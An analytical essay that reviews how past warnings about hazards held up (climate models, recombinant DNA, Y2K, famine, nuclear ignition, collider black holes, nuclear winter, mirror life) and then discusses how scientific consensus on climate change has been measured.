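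Part of the error came from guesses about future emissions. A projection combines such a guess with a theory of how the climate responds, so even a model with perfect physics will project the wrong amount of warming if the guess is wrong, as explained by RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given *forcing*, meaning the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences. They divided the warming by the change in forcing and multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 passed.

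James Hansen of NASA made the best-known projection in 1988, when he told the US Senate that warming had begun. The scenario he considered most plausible overstated later warming by about 54%, and critics still cite it. But the forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than the real one. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of roughly 21%, which is within the margin of error. Hansen had assumed too much methane and too many CFC-like gases, which trap heat as well as destroying ozone. The Montreal Protocol was about to cut the CFC-like gases, so his forecast was too high partly because some of the warming it predicted was averted.

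The correction sometimes counts against the models. Four of the 1970 and 1975 projections had matched measured temperatures only because two errors cancelled out. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the modeled climate too responsive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. One of the four passed the first test but failed the second. The 17 projections also aren't all independent, since three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and two from an earlier one of his. And the study scored only average temperature, not the floods and crop failures that make people worry about warming. For temperature, though, the record is about as good as any group of long-range forecasters can show.

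### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and spread the genes to people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on splicing in DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged in the letter that the danger was hypothetical and that there were few data.

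About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought the restrictions unnecessary, while other scientists thought the field too dangerous to be left to the people working in it. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules in 1976, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of Harvard's experiments for several months.

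The fears faded as evidence came in. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could hardly become an epidemic germ because it colonised the gut poorly. Government scientists then gave mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not catch the virus. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Berg wrote decades later that countless experiments had taken place without a reported incident.

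The Berg letter's warning was a false alarm about tumour viruses in gut bacteria, but it is harder to judge as a warning that splicing genes could make a germ more dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. The letter also asked only for a pause while people learned more, which they did within about five years and with little harm to the field.

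### The year 2000

The warning about two-digit years came with an exact date, and the mechanism was easy to confirm by setting a computer's clock forward. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several such tests, including one in which a Swedish nuclear reactor shut itself down and another in which the security system at a Chrysler factory locked everyone in. The extreme predictions were that faults in the chips inside lifts, power stations and phone networks would trigger one another and bring down the economy.

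Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. Worldwide estimates run from $200 billion, for private organisations alone, to $500 billion.

Many things still went wrong in January 2000, but nearly all were minor. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, some power cuts in Hawaii, and a video shop in New York State that charged a customer $91,250 for a rental apparently 100 years overdue. The Pentagon lost its satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched repair. In the worst case, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The error was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

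In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) assesses whether the spending was necessary by looking at countries that prepared little. Italy's national Y2K body, for example, first met in February 1999, and the country's repairs covered only critical systems. British and American organisations warned travellers about such countries, but little went wrong there. The many small businesses that did nothing in advance and repaired faults as they appeared, an approach Quiggin calls "fix on failure", also avoided disaster. He concludes that most of the money spent specifically on the problem was wasted.

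Italy is a weaker test than it looks, because it did spend money. According to figures reproduced by Thomas, it spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, about half the American figure of $195. Late starters also got more for their money. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but only a few cents by the end, because of automated tools. By then, earlier testers had also shown which equipment was safe to ignore. These advantages can explain how Italy got by on half the American spending, but they hardly explain how small businesses that never checked anything got by.

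Quiggin's better argument is that people could have known beforehand that serious failures were unlikely in 2000. A leading consultancy had predicted that 35% of the failures would happen during 1999, as computers began handling dates in the following year, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. But 1999 passed without a serious failure, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. Tests on embedded chips also gave reason to expect few failures. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reported that experts had expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail, but that by late 1999 the estimate was 0.001%.

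Neither man is neutral, since Thomas ran Y2K services for the accountancy firm Deloitte and Quiggin had publicly called the problem exaggerated before the date. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years afterwards, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone on either side has changed their mind, and that almost nobody did serious peer-reviewed research on the threat. The fairest reading is that the faults were real but the predicted collapse was not. Fixing things only when they fail suits a ticket machine, whose failures are obvious, but not the hospital software, which gave plausible wrong answers for months.

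### Famine and the bet

Ehrlich (1968) wrote in *The Population Bomb* that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." Early editions predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. A 1975 reprint changed the period to "the 1970s and 1980s". Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist who had made his name studying butterflies and the plants they evolved with, according to Smithsonian Magazine. His book sold more than two million copies, and he appeared on one television talk show more than 20 times, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

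Ehrlich's evidence was that population was growing rapidly and that India and other countries already struggled to feed themselves. Both were true, and other writers of the time also forecast famine. But plant breeders had developed short, high-yielding wheat that had already greatly increased harvests in Mexico. India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia killed millions of people over the next two decades, far fewer than the hundreds of millions he had predicted. The world's death rate fell, though he had said nothing could stop it from rising, and birth rates fell too.

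Ehrlich's forecast also caused some harm. After his death, a scientific journal praised him as a visionary. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that his vision had included pressing India into a campaign of coercive sterilisation.

Ehrlich's most famous defeat was a bet on metal prices. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, bet him that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. The loser would pay the difference between that price and the basket's price in 1990, after inflation. The basket ended up costing less than half as much, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

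Ehrlich's loss, which people often cite as proof that scarcity is nothing to worry about, depended on the decade he bet on. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for his side.

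This doesn't show that Ehrlich was right, either. The 98 periods overlap heavily, and a century contains only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count in which Simon won five of ten decades by large margins and also won over the century as a whole. Their own data end in 2007, during a boom in metal prices. In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) also question whether the result supports the conclusions people draw from it. They treat the bet as a financial trade in which Simon sold short a portfolio that Ehrlich had picked.

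Metal prices depend on recessions, cartels and speculators as well as on scarcity, and they have very little to do with whether anyone starves. A second set of bets might not have tested the famine forecast any better. Ehrlich and Schneider, by then a prominent climate scientist worried about warming, later offered Simon new bets, including one on the amount of fertile cropland per person. *Truth Serum*, a post on the economist's blog Bet On It, quotes an analysis in which Ehrlich wins that bet almost automatically because population was growing. He could have won it even if everybody ate better over the decade. The famine forecast can be judged without a bet because it specified when the famine would happen and how large it would be, and it was wrong.

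### Comparing the six

The table rates each warning on the evidence available in its early years, which for leaded petrol means the 1920s. Some ratings are debatable.

| | Stated mechanism | Measurements before the harm | Independent replication | Warner's own speciality | Checkable date and size | Easy for people to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Size only | No |
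| **Leaded petrol** | Yes | In workers only | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Warming** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Year 2000** | Yes | Yes | Of faults, not of collapse | Partly | Date only | Yes |
| **Famine** | Yes | Of population growth | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All six warnings described a mechanism, so having one is not evidence that a warning is true. Whether anyone has tested the step that would turn a small problem into a disaster matters more. For CFCs, that step was the chlorine atom surviving to react again, and other chemists quickly confirmed it. For the year 2000, engineers confirmed thousands of faulty dates but never showed that the faults would spread from one system to the next. Berg's warning depended on a laboratory bacterium escaping and spreading, and the early tests were evidence against this. Ehrlich's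 depended on harvests falling behind population growth, and Mexico's harvests already suggested that they might keep up.

A lack of confirmation counts against a warning only if people have looked for it. Anyone in 1925 who insisted on replicated measurements of harm to the public from leaded petrol would have dismissed Henderson's warning, and kept dismissing it for forty years, because almost nobody independent of the industry was taking such measurements.

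A warner's speciality is not a very reliable guide to whether the warning will hold up. Ehrlich fits the stereotype of the scientist who strays outside his field, but so does Patterson, and Kehoe used that argument against him. Rowland and Molina were also new to atmospheric science. Berg and his co-signatories were among the best molecular biologists alive, and their letter would have passed Mazur's test of coming from scientists at recognised institutions. But they lacked expertise in how epidemics spread. Similarly, the programmers of the 1990s understood dates in software far better than they understood how a bank or a railway copes when its software breaks.

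Specific dates and figures make a warning easier to check, but they don't separate the warnings that held up from those that failed. Two of the failed warnings had firm deadlines, while Henderson gave no figures and described the next half-century fairly well.

The clearest difference is how easily people could adapt. A farmer with poor yields or a company with faulty software suffers from the problem directly, and so has a strong reason to fix it. A driver burning leaded petrol in 1950 was mostly harming other people, who couldn't see or avoid the lead. CFCs and carbon dioxide are even harder to adapt to, because they stay in the air for decades or longer after people stop emitting them. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend tend to underestimate how readily people fix problems that hurt them directly. But a hazard can be real even if it is easy to fix. The date bugs were real, and people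 fixed many of them because they had been warned.

Six cases can illustrate these patterns but not prove them. If a feature has nothing to do with whether warnings are true but happens to apply to three of the six, it has a 1 in 10 chance of splitting them perfectly, because two of the 20 ways to choose three cases pick out all the successes or all the failures. With six independent features of this kind, the chance of at least one perfect split is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Anybody filling in the table also knows how each case turned out, which makes it easy to rate a doubtful cell to fit the pattern. A different choice of cases could also change the result. Replacing leaded petrol with thalidomide would remove the split on adaptation, because the thalidomide warning was true even though women could simply stop taking the pills.

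## What is the record of warnings about humanity as a whole?

Four of the best-documented warnings of possible global catastrophe concern a nuclear explosion that ignites the atmosphere, a particle collider that makes a black hole, a nuclear war that darkens the sky, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. None has come true, but for very different reasons, and how reassuring the record is depends on those reasons.

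### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air or the sea enough to make atomic nuclei fuse, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until it consumed the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats a remark from the period that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

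Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. Some accounts, including Hackaday's, wrongly date the report to six months before the test. A fire keeps burning only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly through radiation from its electrons, which escapes because air is transparent. The three physicists compared this loss with the energy that colliding nitrogen nuclei could release. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nuclei reacted whenever they touched.

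The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature, and a further effect would then have drained the energy away. The physicists concluded that nobody could reasonably expect the reaction to spread. They also thought their argument was complicated and poorly supported by experiment, so they recommended more work.

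Later recollections left out these qualifications. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Since the first nuclear test, governments have set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the largest about 2,000 times as powerful as that test. None ignited the atmosphere, which confirmed the calculations that had refuted this fear.

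### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists expected any such hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and two theorists had suggested using the collider to test whether it existed. Critics reasonably asked why the planet's safety should depend on a theory that still needed testing.

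In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an answer that didn't rely on Hawking radiation alone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe it as three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

1. Several different physical theories imply that the holes would evaporate.
2. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, so if stable holes were possible, nature would already have made some. For those to have been harmless while the collider's were dangerous, the holes would have to lose their electric charge quickly. Known physics suggests that a hole unable to evaporate couldn't do this either.
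3. Even a stable, uncharged hole would either need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that the probability was less than 10⁻⁴⁰, or one in ten thousand trillion trillion trillion. Here too, physicists had refuted the fear on paper before the collider produced its first collisions in 2009. Nobody has detected a black hole there.

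### When the safety argument is wrong

Nobody should take a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ at face value, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is so much larger. Ord and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its own reasoning is correct.

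Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the reasoning is flawed. The total chance is then 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

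Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest number to defend. A faulty proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge likely to fall. If someone put the chance of catastrophe after a failed argument at one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion. But they would need a separate reason for that confidence, because they could no longer rely on the failed argument.

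The one in a thousand chance of a flaw has somewhat better support. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. Physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers, but their arguments can be long. One analysis of an earlier collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of its producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

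The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo is an example of such an error by capable people with every reason to be careful. On 1 March 1954 the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, though its designers at Los Alamos had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the physics but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

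Bravo exceeded its prediction by a factor of between 1.9 and 3.75. The ignition report's narrowest margin was 1.6, so an error as large as Bravo's, in the wrong direction, could have eliminated it. The comparison is a little unfair, because that margin already included exaggerated dangers and applied to temperatures that no bomb could reach, but it shows why a physicist would want more than one safeguard.

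Giddings and Mangano's answer had three arguments. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the same two people wrote all three, so a single misunderstanding could make them all fail. Ord and colleagues recommend asking other researchers to reproduce the calculations, and setting up a team to argue that the danger is real.

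Ord and colleagues also wanted more analysis before the collider started. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep the expected deaths under 1,000. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, so the two worries cancel.

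The formula makes little difference to larger estimates. Allowing for a flaw might move a 10% risk to 10.001%. The formula therefore matters far less for AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny" (*Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023).

### Nuclear winter

After a nuclear war, more people might die of hunger than from the bombs, many of them in countries that were not bombed. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued in *Science* that smoke from burning cities would block most sunlight. They estimated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C after a war of several thousand megatons. In the same issue, 20 biologists led by Paul Ehrlich, who had earlier forecast famine, wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

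These temperatures came from a crude climate model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which would keep the land warmer. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model gave much milder cooling. They judged the apocalyptic version of nuclear winter very improbable, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn" instead.

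In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across southern Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf, but most of it stayed low enough for the weather to remove it within days or weeks, and Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. The fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because scattered wells burn differently from a city. But they showed that soot doesn't always reach the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out.

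More advanced climate models then revived the warning. In 2007, Alan Robock and two colleagues calculated that 150 million tonnes of smoke in the upper atmosphere would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8°C, and that about half of the cooling would remain after a decade. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Both studies assumed how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos instead simulated the fires, for a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and found that very little soot rose high enough to last. Robock and others objected that the simulated area contained too little fuel.

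Researchers now disagree mostly about how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere in a nuclear war. Fear of extinction has eased greatly since 1983, but fear of a global catastrophe remains credible and untested.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already build mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a whole organism made of such mirror-image molecules. It couldn't evolve from ordinary life, so somebody would have to build it.

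In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, as might the viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Most antibiotics wouldn't fit their targets. The bacterium couldn't digest much of the world's food, but it might live on simple substances with no handedness, such as carbon dioxide, as some ordinary bacteria do. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that even if doctors developed treatments for people, nobody could realistically treat every vulnerable animal and plant.

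Scientists had raised the same concern in *Science* in 1992, as Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror*. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Some signatories of the 2024 warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. That makes the warning more credible, because they were arguing against their own research.

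Other scientists doubt the danger is so great. In Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror-image proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) refers to an "emerging scientific consensus" about the risks. But at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that views still varied and that significant evidence was missing.

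Researchers can already gather some of that evidence without a mirror bacterium, just as biologists in the 1970s could test their fears about recombinant DNA on a weakened germ. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The group is also offering grants for laboratory tests of how the immune system responds to mirror molecules.

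Institutions have responded quickly to the risk of mirror life, even though WHO puts the hazard at least a decade away. Several American funders have refused to pay for work to create it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for governments to agree on "red lines". Most of this is advice, and promising not to create mirror life is easy while nobody is able to. Scientists still disagree about the harder question of whether to allow a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome has legitimate uses but would bring a mirror cell closer.

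*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. In November 2026 mirror life was still hypothetical, though *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect it. People have acted on this warning without testing it, and if they continue to refrain from creating mirror life, nobody will find out whether the warning was true.

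### Every prophecy so far has failed

Failed predictions of the end of the world give some reason to doubt new warnings of extinction, as sceptics often argue. But a prediction has failed only if somebody did the dangerous thing and the disaster didn't follow. Nuclear tests and the collider meet that condition. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war or released a mirror bacterium, so warnings about those don't count as failed predictions.

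Even 20 warnings that really failed would prove little. If 20 technologies each carried a 5% chance of ending humanity, there would still be a 36% chance that none of them did.

A more radical reply is that a clean record is the only kind anyone could observe. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop this idea for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. If 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and only one eruption in ten leaves survivors, then about 500 planets escape an eruption and 50 more survive one. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption, so the geological records of these planets would show a frequency 5.5 times lower than the true one.

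The discrepancy is greater for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in past frequencies. They criticise the collider's official safety study for citing the long survival of the solar system as reassurance.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) thinks this neglects half of the evidence. Survivors do see too few eruptions for any given level of danger, but their survival is evidence that the danger is low. He shows that the two effects cancel.

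Suppose the geological record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, or one in eleven. Survivors would be about 15 times more likely to find such a record if the true chance per period were one in two than if it were one in eleven. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But if the chance were one in two, life would have had only about a 1 in 515,000 chance of lasting 22 periods, compared with 15% if it were one in eleven. Together, these facts favour one in eleven by more than 5,000 to 1, so geologists can trust the rate they observe.

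The natural objection is that people could never have observed their own extinction, so they can't learn anything from its absence. Thomas answers with an imaginary Martian who watches the Earth from safety and could have seen it destroyed. After a long quiet period, the Martian would conclude that fatal eruptions were rare. A person on Earth has essentially the same information, so it would be strange for them to conclude something different merely because they live there.

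Thomas expects some philosophers to resist the step about how people should reason when chance events affect how many observers exist. He replies that nobody estimating a coin's bias should have to worry about how many people its tosses will bring into existence. His position seems stronger because it requires only the usual rules of evidence.

The dispute also affects the case for distrusting safety arguments. Ord and colleagues' main example of a flawed collider analysis ignored the anthropic shadow. An American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the supposed mistake in 2005. If Thomas is right, the original analysis was sound on this point and the correction was mistaken, but either way someone published a faulty argument about whether a collider could destroy the planet.

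If survival does count as evidence, its value depends on how long people have survived the hazard. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years. With a constant natural extinction risk of 1 in 67,000 a year, the species would have had only a 5% chance of lasting that long, so the true natural risk is probably lower. The same calculation for the 81 years since the first nuclear test rules out only a yearly risk above about 3.6%. A risk of 1% a year would make extinction within a century more likely than not, yet humanity would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026. Past survival is even weaker evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet, because people have never been exposed to it.

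## How is scientific consensus measured?

People judging the dangers of a technology that nobody has built have to rely largely on specialists' opinions. Climate scientists and their critics have argued for over twenty years about how to measure such opinion. Researchers have done it by reading published papers, surveying scientists, and comparing the publication records of people who signed opposing public statements. With all three methods, they found that specialists overwhelmingly accept that humans are warming the planet, but the percentage depends heavily on which people or papers they counted.

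### Reading the papers

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of scientific papers from 1993 to 2003 that matched the phrase "global climate change". According to Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science, 75% agreed that global warming was man-made, 25% took no position, and none disagreed.

Volunteers from the same website later produced the famous figure of 97%. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers, who couldn't see the authors' names, rated each abstract on a seven-point scale from endorsing human causation to rejecting it. Their ratings differed for a third of the abstracts. After they had compared reasons they still differed on 16%, which a third person settled. Cook, Nuccitelli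 and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*, give the final counts:

| Position taken in the abstract | Abstracts |
|---|---|
| Humans caused most of the warming | 64 |
| Humans are causing warming, amount not stated | 922 |
| Human causation implied | 2,910 |
| No position | 7,930 |
| Cause uncertain | 40 |
| Human causation rejected or minimised | 78 |

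The first three rows add up to 3,896 endorsements, which is 97.1% of the 4,014 abstracts that had a position and 32.6% of all 11,944 abstracts. Both percentages are correct, but the lower one is easy to misread, since nearly all of the other two thirds had no position and fewer than 1% disagreed.

Many abstracts that took no position belonged to papers that did. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own full papers, 35.5% of the papers took no position, compared with 66.4% of the abstracts. Of the papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human causation. These made up about 63% of all the self-rated papers. However, only 14% of the authors replied.

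Three quarters of the endorsements were only implied, for example by a paper on storing carbon in soil to limit climate change. The result depends heavily on how readily raters count such papers as endorsements. Cook and colleagues re-rated 894 papers from the same period and search phrase that Oreskes had used, and counted 28% as endorsements, compared with her 75%. She had assumed that papers on the effects of warming, or on ways to limit it, accepted that humans were causing it. Neither count found any rejections, and that finding is more robust than either percentage.

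Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, dropped 282 that weren't about climate itself, and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. They counted papers that stated no position as agreeing, which gave a consensus of 99.85%, and pointed out that geologists no longer write that they accept plate tectonics. They also used a program to pick out the 1,000 papers that most resembled earlier sceptical ones, based on words such as "cosmic" and "rays", and found 28 sceptical papers among them.

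Lynas and colleagues would have reported 99.53% agreement if they had used Cook's counting rule, and Cook's abstracts would already have shown about 99% if counted by the Lynas rule. Some of the apparent rise since 2013 therefore comes from a change in the counting.

### Tol's objections

The economist Richard Tol thinks the consensus is real but that Cook and colleagues failed to demonstrate it. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), Tol pointed out that searching for "global climate change" instead of "climate change" had excluded about 75% of the relevant papers, though he couldn't tell which way this biased the result. The average rating also drifted as the volunteers rated the abstracts, perhaps because they got tired, and Cook wouldn't release data on who rated each abstract and when.

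Tol also estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were wrong, and that correcting them would lower the consensus to 91%. This calculation fails because he assumed that errors would follow the same pattern in every category. As a result, his correction moved about 300 abstracts from "no position" to "rejection", although the volunteers had found only 78 rejections in total. In their reply, Cook and colleagues reported that only 1.8% of the disagreements over "no position" abstracts had ended in a rejection. With the corrections the volunteers actually made, the consensus stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%.

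Tol's objection about relevance was stronger. Most of the abstracts concerned the effects of warming or policies against it, and an expert on carbon taxes has no special knowledge of what heats the atmosphere. Tol found agreement of about 93% or 94% among papers on methods and past climates, which are closer to the question, compared with about 99% among the others. The lower figure is still a huge majority, but it means roughly twice as much dissent as the headline figure.

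In *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), Tol objected again that nobody had tested for differences between raters and that many abstracts were unaccounted for. He also argued that the result differed from those of earlier studies. Cook and researchers who had run several of those studies replied that year. They put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90% to 100%, depending on the question and the sample, and said that Tol had found lower figures by including people who weren't climate experts. One of his figures, 7%, came from a subgroup of people unconvinced by the evidence, so it couldn't measure how common such people were. Counting abstracts that state no position as lacking support would also put the consensus below 35%, and the same method would find no consensus on plate tectonics.

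The researchers who replied were defending their own work, but they were right about the 7% and about silence. Their best argument was that other studies had reached similar figures without Cook's volunteers.

### Asking the scientists

A survey can record the views of scientists whose papers never mention the cause of warming. In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Doran and Zimmerman (2009) noted that only 52% of Americans thought most climate scientists agreed that the Earth had been warming. They asked 3,146 Earth scientists whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures, and 82% said yes. The figure was 77% among those who neither specialised in climate nor published research. It was 97% among climatologists who actively published on climate change, but that group was small, and 75 of its 77 members said yes.

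The question was also easy to agree with. Someone who attributed most of the warming to the sun and a fifth of it to humans could truthfully have said yes. In a 2013 survey of the American Meteorological Society, 93% of the members who specialised in climate and published mostly on it thought humans had contributed to the warming, but 78% said it was mostly caused by humans. Another 10% said humans and nature were equally responsible.

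In *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues later put the stricter question to geoscientists at universities and research institutions. They invited 10,929 people, and 2,780 (25%) replied. Agreement ranged from 91% to 100% depending on how they defined an expert. Of 153 people whose climate publications they had checked, 98.7% said that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity.

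Three quarters of the people invited to take the climate survey never answered, and doubters may have been more likely to ignore the invitation. But counts of abstracts don't depend on replies, and they showed just as little dissent. Surveys, in turn, can pick up doubts that scientists keep out of their papers. The case for a climate consensus is strong largely because methods with such different weaknesses produced nearly the same result.

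### Comparing the signatories

In 2010 William Anderegg and three colleagues compared researchers who were convinced that humans had caused most of the recent warming with those who were unconvinced, sorting them by the public statements they had signed. They examined 1,372 researchers, 908 of whom had published at least 20 papers on climate, according to The Journalist's Resource, a guide to research for reporters.

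About a third of the 1,372 researchers were unconvinced. Scientific American reported that 93 of these had written the 20 papers needed to stay in the comparison, about a tenth of the 908 researchers who remained. Of the 200 most prolific researchers, five (2.5%) were unconvinced.

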